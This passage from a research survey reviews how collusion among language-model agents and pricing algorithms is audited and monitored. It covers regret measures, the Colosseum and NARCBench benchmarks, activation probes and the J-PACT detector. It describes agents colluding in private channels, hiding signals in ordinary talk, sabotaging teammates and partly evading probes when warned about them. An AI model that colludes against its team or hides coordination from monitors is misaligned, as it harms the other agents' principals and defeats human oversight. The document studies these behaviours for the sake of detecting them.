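In an example from the paper, seller 1 has a cost of 0.1 and seller 2 has a cost of 0.2. Each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. The sellers would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 if they competed, and could earn more by colluding on 0.60 and 0.66. When seller 2 charges 0.66, the share of buyers who choose seller 1 at a price of *p* (up to 0.66) is about 0.942 − *p*. Seller 1 therefore earns

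(0.60 − 0.10) × (0.942 − 0.60) ≈ 0.171

a round at the collusive price. Its best price would have been about 0.52, which earns 0.177. The regret is only about 0.006 a round, so the regulator needs enough data to tell it from zero.

The regulator also needs to know what the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge, so the program must vary its price at random and record the probability of each price, the price it drew, and the resulting sales. If it draws a price one time in ten, each sale at that price counts ten times in the estimate. The original audit requires the program to give every available price some chance. Hartline and colleagues argue that a program that already prices well can vary its prices this way with little loss of profit.

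*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) drops this requirement. Its audit calculates the highest regret compatible with the seller's records, and the seller passes if this is low. A seller that has never tried a lower price would usually fail, because its records can't rule out that a lower price would have been much more profitable.

More seriously, the regulator does not know the seller's costs. Hartline and colleagues therefore let a seller pass the audit if its prices would be reasonable for some plausible cost. In the example, 0.60 would be the best price for a seller with a cost of about 0.26, so seller 1 can pass by acting as though its cost were 0.26 instead of 0.1. The audit can catch only pricing that no single cost explains. If seller 1 switched between 0.50 and 0.60 while seller 2 stayed at 0.66, then 0.50 would be the best price for a cost of about 0.06 and 0.60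 for a cost of about 0.26, so at least one of the prices must have been a poor choice.

Hartline and colleagues accept this limitation because a regulator cannot know what sellers are thinking, and they point out that American courts already require evidence of an agreement, not just of high prices. They suggest a stricter audit for platforms to which sellers report their costs. The audit also allows sellers to raise prices together for ordinary reasons, as hotels in a business district do on weekdays.

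An honest seller can pass the audit regardless of what its rivals do, but the audit does not test whether sellers acted jointly. It also protects buyers fully only if every seller has to pass, since Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found that prices can stay high when only one of two sellers has low swap regret. A looser audit that compared the seller's profit only with the profit from the best single price would be worse. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* shows that a rival can manipulate a seller that meets only this standard into charging high prices.

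### Regret in a team with a shared goal

*Colosseum* measures regret in teams of language-model agents that are supposed to cooperate. In one task, agents acting as hospital departments schedule patients while a provisioner agent moves supplies between hospitals. In another, agents claim software tickets on behalf of engineers, and in a third they schedule meetings. The agents exchange messages for several rounds and then choose their actions. A formula gives the reward for any combination of choices, so researchers can calculate, without rerunning the models, what the reward would have been if some agents had chosen differently.

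Suppose four agents each claim a ticket. A and B secretly agree to tell the others that a good ticket has gone. A then earns 9 and B earns 10, and neither could have done better by switching. C earns 5 and D earns 4, although either could have earned 8 from the ticket that nobody claimed. Two measures describe the result:

- **Overall regret** is the best possible total minus the actual total. If the best possible total is 32, this is 32 − 28 = 4.
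- **Coalition advantage** is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it. C's regret is 3, D's is 4 and the colluders' is zero, so the advantage is 3.5.

As a baseline, the researchers use runs in which all agents share one public channel.

In the main experiment, two agents also had a private channel. The pair's advantage rose for 11 of 19 models with ordinary instructions, and for 15 when the researchers told the two agents to maximise their own joint reward. If private channels had no effect, at least 11 increases would still occur by chance about a third of the time, so the count under ordinary instructions is, by itself, weak evidence of collusion. At least 15 increases would occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time.

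A private channel also lets two agents exchange more information, and *Colosseum* cannot fully separate this benefit from the effect of secrecy. In one private message, an agent with ordinary instructions said which task it was claiming and suggested that the two avoid duplicate tasks. Such normal teamwork could still leave the pair better off than the rest of the team.

### When messages and actions disagree

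A judge model, GPT-5.4, also rated the agents' messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. With ordinary instructions, the private channel raised this rating by at least one point for only 2 of the 19 models, although the pair's advantage rose for 11. *Colosseum* uses the term "hidden collusion" for an advantage that the messages do not reveal. Some of these cases may be chance or efficient teamwork, but a monitor that read only the messages would miss any that were collusion.

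The judge may also have responded to style. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote tersely and its rating didn't change, while models whose ratings rose, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote longer, less direct text. Across models, the rating correlated only weakly with the advantage (−0.24 under ordinary instructions and −0.14 when the pair had instructions to favour itself).

Agents sometimes plan to collude but fail to carry out the plan, perhaps because they coordinate badly or lack the means. *Colosseum* calls this "collusion on paper". When the researchers told agents acting as hospital departments to sabotage the team even at their own expense, those running on Kimi-K2 raised overall regret to only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as an honest team. Coalitions that included the provisioner raised it to between 0.16 and 0.3 because they controlled the supplies.

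Attempts at persuasion could even backfire. In the ticket task, colluders who claimed authority over the others or offered favours sometimes had more than 2.5 times the regret of colluders who did neither, because the two colluders went after the same ticket. A judge could reasonably rate their messages as collusive, even though the plan mostly hurt the colluders themselves.

Overall regret can miss collusion too. When coalitions with a provisioner worked for their own benefit, the team's overall regret stayed at the level of honest teams, although the coalition usually gained relative to the others. Coalition advantage can reveal this, but an auditor has to know which agents to test. *Colosseum* assumes that the auditor knows. An auditor who instead checked all 15 possible pairs in a team of six would probably find one that looked favoured purely by chance.

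### Reading the messages

A monitor that reads only text can miss collusion if agents hide their signals in ordinary-looking sentences. Rose and colleagues included such cases in NARCBench, a set of scenarios for testing monitors. In one part, an agent counts cards at blackjack and signals the count to a partner through remarks at the table, in a code they agreed on privately. Language models that read the transcripts could not tell these games from honest ones unless they had seen examples of this kind of code. Claude Sonnet, which had seen only examples of collusion in committees, caught 11 of 20.

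NARCBench's core set has 50 committee scenarios from 17 areas, such as medicine and finance. In each scenario, four agents discuss a case and vote between two options. In collusive runs, some agents have private instructions to steer the vote towards the worse option, and they plan in a private channel first.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, used the same scenarios to test how well monitors work before the vote. They ran 2,500 committee discussions, with three to eight agents running on Qwen3-14B, and 1,476 code-review discussions. In 1,000 of the committee discussions, some members received a private brief to push for one option, the target, without being noticed. In 412 of these, every colluder voted for the target.

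The usual measure of a monitor's accuracy is AUROC, the chance that it gives a random collusive case a higher score than a random innocent one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. After the vote, two language-model judges each scored 0.97 at recognising successful collusion. But a rule that flagged any vote for the target scored 0.990, because the researchers had defined successful collusion by those votes. This rule can't be used before the vote, when the judges' AUROC on all attempts was only 0.67. NARCBench also scores its core runs after the vote, so Mohsin and Rahman argue that its results have the same flaw.

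In 57 per cent of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, so even a monitor that judged public arguments perfectly would have missed them. Most of these attempts failed, and they made up only 19 per cent of the successful attempts, but an operator would presumably want to know about failed attempts too.

To estimate how much the public arguments could reveal, Mohsin and Rahman had another model label which option each message supported. Its labels matched the majority of three human readers on 97 per cent of 60 sampled messages. They then trained a classifier on every member's position in every round. When its threshold was set to flag only 1 per cent of innocent discussions, it caught 5 per cent of the attempts at collusion.

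This limit applies only to monitors that track who supports what, although Mohsin and Rahman treat it as a limit for text monitors in general. At the same rate of false alarms, a classifier based on word counts caught 20 per cent of attempts and one of the judges caught 25 per cent, perhaps by picking up tone or hedging. Mohsin and Rahman are still right that a monitor with access to more than the public messages has an advantage that better analysis of those messages cannot remove.

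### Reading internal activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the model's behaviour. Researchers have used probes to tell when a single model is lying, even if its words look honest.

Rose and colleagues trained a probe on activations from colluding and honest committee members. The training finds a direction *d* along which the two groups differ most clearly. For a new agent with activations *z*, the probe multiplies each number in *z* by the matching number in *d* and adds up the results:

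*s* = *z* · *d*

A higher score means the agent's activations look more like a colluder's. The monitor must then combine the scores of all the agents. It can use the highest score alone, which Rose and colleagues call Peak Suspicion. A monitor designed on the assumption that two of the four agents collude can instead subtract the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which they call Deception Split. The table gives three invented examples.

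| Case | Agents' scores | Peak Suspicion | Deception Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two colluders | 2.1, 1.9, 0.1, −0.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| A topic that raises every score | 2.1, 1.9, 1.9, 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| One unusual honest agent | 2.1, 0.1, 0, −0.1 | 2.1 | 1.15 |

Deception Split is better at ignoring a suspicious-sounding topic, but it works less well when three agents collude or only one has a high score. Other rules compare the agents' full activations instead of their scores. Rose and colleagues know of no rule that is best for every group size and signal strength, and in their experiments the best rule varied with the model and the task.

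On the core scenarios, the probes reached an AUROC of 1.00 for all four models tested. Each probe was trained on 16 of the 17 areas and tested on the remaining one. Probes trained only on committees also transferred well to the blackjack games, where the best rule for each model scored between 0.99 and 1.00. The probes did this well even though the transcripts seemed to contain little evidence of collusion.

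The rules transferred much less well to a third set of scenarios, which covers other kinds of work and includes sabotaged code review, stock manipulation and slanted news. With the threshold set for 1 per cent false alarms, the best rule caught 38 per cent of the collusive runs in the one model for which Rose and colleagues report this figure. This figure is uncertain because the full set has only 36 honest runs, too few to measure a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

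### Instructions and decisions

All the colluders in NARCBench had received instructions to collude, and none of the honest agents had. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting the instructions, whether or not the agent meant to follow them. To separate instructions from intent, Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same brief and invitation as the colluders, plus a note that they had decided not to take part. These agents then refused in the private channel.

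A probe trained in the same way as NARCBench's was about as accurate as guessing at distinguishing colluders from these refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt another published detector, AcMAS, which flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It flagged 88 per cent of colluders, 85 per cent of refusers and 76 per cent of agents that had a private channel and used it honestly, compared with 19 per cent of ordinary committee members.

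Training a new probe with refusers among the innocent examples seemed to solve the problem. This probe separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00 and caught 86 per cent of attempts at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. But the refusers' prompts contained a note that the colluders' prompts did not, so the probe might have been detecting the note. When the researchers removed the brief, the note and the private messages from the model's input and scored the same messages again, the AUROC fell to 0.61.

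The fall was smaller in other settings. Without the instructions, the AUROC was 0.75 for code review, 0.77 for the larger Qwen3-32B and 0.80 for Mistral-Small-24B. The probe was not trained on text with the instructions removed, which may have lowered its accuracy for reasons unrelated to collusion. But other tests also suggest that it relied mainly on the prompt. It flagged 59 per cent of discussions with agents that had the brief but neither made a private deal nor voted for the target. When it ran during the discussion, it usually raised an alarm in the same round that the brief arrived.

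A much cruder classifier, which used only message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size, also did well on the original task, separating colluders from ordinary members with an AUROC of 0.88. Its AUROC for separating colluders from refusers was 0.54, close to chance. Without refusers in the test, it is hard to tell whether a monitor with a good score is detecting collusion.

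### Choices and goals without instructions

Mohsin and Rahman also looked for signs of the agents' own decisions. They gave agents the collusion brief with the words "whether you go along is your decision" and trained a probe to separate those that joined from those that refused. All the agents had the same prompt, so the probe could not use the prompt to tell them apart. The table compares this probe with the one trained on refusers that had a note.

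| AUROC for separating | Trained with instructed refusers | Trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders from refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instructions removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Colluders from honest coordinators, instructions removed | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Agents that chose to join from those that refused | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The 0.73 suggests that activations carry some information about an agent's decision as well as its instructions. But the probe trained on free choices was a poor monitor. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, it caught 19 per cent of attempts, and 45 per cent after the researchers added more kinds of honest agents to its training data. Most of its worst false alarms came from honest agents that had agreed on something in private. Adding more examples of agents that joined in collusion did not improve the probe.

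In another experiment, the researchers put the goal into the model's weights. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on colluders' replies, with the brief removed, and another on honest coordinators' replies. Both copies then received the same honest instructions in ten new scenarios. In a pilot, the copy trained on colluders' replies voted for the target 96 per cent of the time, and the other copy never did.

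The probe trained with instructed refusers separated the two copies with an AUROC of 0.995, so it does not respond only to instructions in the prompt. It remained accurate on messages written before any colluder had argued for the target in public. However, its usual threshold no longer worked. The probe flagged every discussion with the collusive copy, but also 21 per cent of those with the honest copy and 28 per cent of those with the original model. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14 per cent of the collusive discussions.

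Mohsin and Rahman conclude that probes mostly detect a collusive goal that the agent has not refused, wherever the goal came from. They acknowledge that the fine-tuned copy may also have kept traces of the colluders' writing style, which the probe might have detected. Erasing the probe's direction from the colluders' activations reduced their success rate from 41 to 26 per cent, so the model seems to use this information when it colludes. Adding the direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude.

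A probe may therefore be most useful when the operator can't see an agent's instructions, for example because an attacker has slipped them in. It might also detect a goal the agent acquired in training, if the operator resets the threshold. But agents can partly evade it. Telling agents about the monitor cut the share of attempts it caught from 87 to 71 per cent, and telling colluders to evade it cut that to 55 per cent. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

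### Comparing what agents share

*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) tries to detect collusion without training on labelled examples. It uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates how activations in a middle layer tend to affect the model's later output. The lens translates the activations into a list of words the model is inclined to output, even if it never does. The paper calls this representation the J-space.

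Just before each DeepSeek-V4-Flash agent replied, the lens showed words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse for 86 of 100 colluders in NARCBench's core scenarios. It showed such words for 33 of the same 100 agents when they had honest instructions. The difference was clearest for words of remorse, which appeared for 51 agents when they colluded and 3 when they had honest instructions.

The comparison is less persuasive for two reasons. The researchers chose the words from those unusually common among the colluders, which made a difference between the groups more likely. The honest agents had also never read an instruction to deceive anyone, so the words could reflect reading the instruction rather than deciding to follow it. Testing agents that read such an instruction but refused, like Mohsin and Rahman's, would help distinguish these explanations.

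The blackjack experiment provides stronger evidence that the lens picks up something the model uses. When the researchers swapped the internal representations of "hot" and "negative" in the agent receiving the signal, that agent read 57 per cent of negative counts as hot, up from 2 per cent. Swapping random pairs of words had no such effect.

Their detector, J-PACT, looks for ideas that two agents share with each other more than with the rest of the group. Suppose the word "mislead" accounts for 4 per cent of what the lens finds in agent A, 9 per cent in B, and 1 per cent each in C and D. J-PACT measures how much a pair shares a word by multiplying the two agents' shares and taking the square root. For A and B this is

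√(0.04 × 0.09) = 0.06.

The four pairs that combine A or B with an outsider average 0.025, so A and B share 0.035 more with each other than they do with outsiders on average. J-PACT averages such differences over words, layers and rounds, then scores the group by its most suspicious pair. The table compares J-PACT's average AUROC over four models with that of NARCBench's probes.

| Scenarios | NARCBench probes | J-PACT |
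|---|---|---|
| Committees | 0.993 | 0.921 |
| Blackjack | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Other kinds of work | 0.729 | 0.519 |

J-PACT did nearly as well as the trained probes on the committees and in blackjack, and it improved with more rounds. It did no better than chance on the other kinds of work. Agents in those tasks have different roles, so two honest reviewers share ideas that a developer doesn't, and J-PACT had only one observation of each agent. J-PACT also requires all the agents to run on the same model.

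When J-PACT flagged a committee or blackjack run, it almost always separated the two colluders from the other two agents, but it could not identify which pair was colluding. The colluders also share a private instruction, so J-PACT, like the probes, may partly detect which agents received one.

### How many alarms would be true

Collusion may be rare among a company's ordinary agents. If so, most of a monitor's alarms could be false even if it rarely flags honest behaviour. Suppose 10 of 10,000 episodes are collusive. A monitor that catches 45 per cent of them, like the best version of the probe trained on free choices, raises 4 or 5 true alarms. If it also flags 1 per cent of the other 9,990 episodes, it raises about 100 false alarms, so only about 4 per cent of its alarms are true.

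The table shows the same calculation for other results from Mohsin and Rahman.

| Probe | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on free choices | 1% | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| Trained on free choices | 0.1% | 2.4 | 10 | 19% |
| Trained with instructed refusers | 1% | 8.6 | 100 | 8% |
| Trained with instructed refusers | 0.1% | 7.0 | 10 | 41% |

A stricter threshold makes each alarm more trustworthy but misses more collusion. The probe trained with instructed refusers scores higher mostly because it detects the brief, so its scores might not hold for agents that have no brief.

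Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even when its AUROC is high. The version of the free-choice probe that caught 45 per cent of attempts had an AUROC of 0.91, but most of its alarms would be false. The false-alarm rate can also change when a monitor is used on a new task. Mohsin and Rahman set a threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent on one task, and found a rate of 2.5 or 4.0 per cent on the other, depending on which task they used to set the threshold. At 4 per cent, the company would have about 400 false alarms to investigate.

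The monitor could still save work, because someone who investigated the about 100 flagged episodes would find nearly half the collusion after reading 1 per cent of the records. But it would be unwise to shut agents down automatically on such evidence. The alarms would be much more reliable if collusion were common. If 5,000 of the 10,000 episodes were collusive, the same monitor would raise 2,250 true alarms and 50 false ones.

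### Collusion that nobody instructed

Regret does not depend on why agents behave as they do, so auditors can measure it whether or not anyone told the agents to collude. Suppose two Q-learners had settled on the monopoly price in the market described earlier. Either could have earned about a fifth more per round by charging 1.70 while the other's price stayed the same. An auditor who knew their costs would find substantial regret, but one who didn't could mistake them for honest sellers with costs of about 1.54 instead of 1. The audit also needs records in which the sellers keep varying their prices, and Q-learners stop doing this as their exploration fades. Even with usable records, the audit could not distinguish two sellers that sustain each other's high prices from two that have each failed to find a more profitable price.

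In the peer-verification game, agents come to approve each other's work without reading it. A program can check whether the complete log arrived before each acceptance, as Luo and colleagues did in training. This check identifies every broken rule, but it cannot show whether two agents agreed to break the rules or decided to separately.

The agents' messages can sometimes reveal collusion, but the evidence on how often is mixed. Mohsin and Rahman tested a word-count classifier on Shi and colleagues' published records of the game. It reached an AUROC of 0.89 because the agents discussed the collusion openly. Rose and colleagues ran the game again with a Qwen3 model and found at least one improper acceptance in 229 of 480 episodes. According to a judge model, the agents' reasons and private notes mentioned collusion in only 2 of those 229. The results may differ partly because of the choice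 of model, since Gemini 3.7 Flash usually made an explicit deal in this game and some other models rarely did. They may also differ because the judge was given the agents' reasons and notes, while the classifier could use what the agents had said to each other. Rose and colleagues could not determine whether their agents had colluded deliberately or just judged badly.

Probes trained on instructed collusion mostly failed in these tests. Mohsin and Rahman's probe had an AUROC of 0.50 on Shi and colleagues' records. On Rose and colleagues' own episodes, Peak Suspicion and Deception Split also did no better than chance, while a rule that used the agents' full activations had a weak but above-chance AUROC of 0.73. The agents that chose freely whether to join a scheme more closely resemble agents that collude uninstructed, but they too had read an invitation to collude and had not come up with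 the idea themselves.

Molinari and Bettineschi propose J-PACT for detecting collusion that nobody anticipated, such as the attack on Hugging Face, because it needs no labelled examples. However, they tested it only on agents instructed to collude, and it can detect only behaviour that sets a pair apart from the rest of the group. If every reviewer in a company came to accept work without reading it, no pair would stand out. J-PACT could not score the peer-verification game because the game has only two agents, with no others to compare them to.
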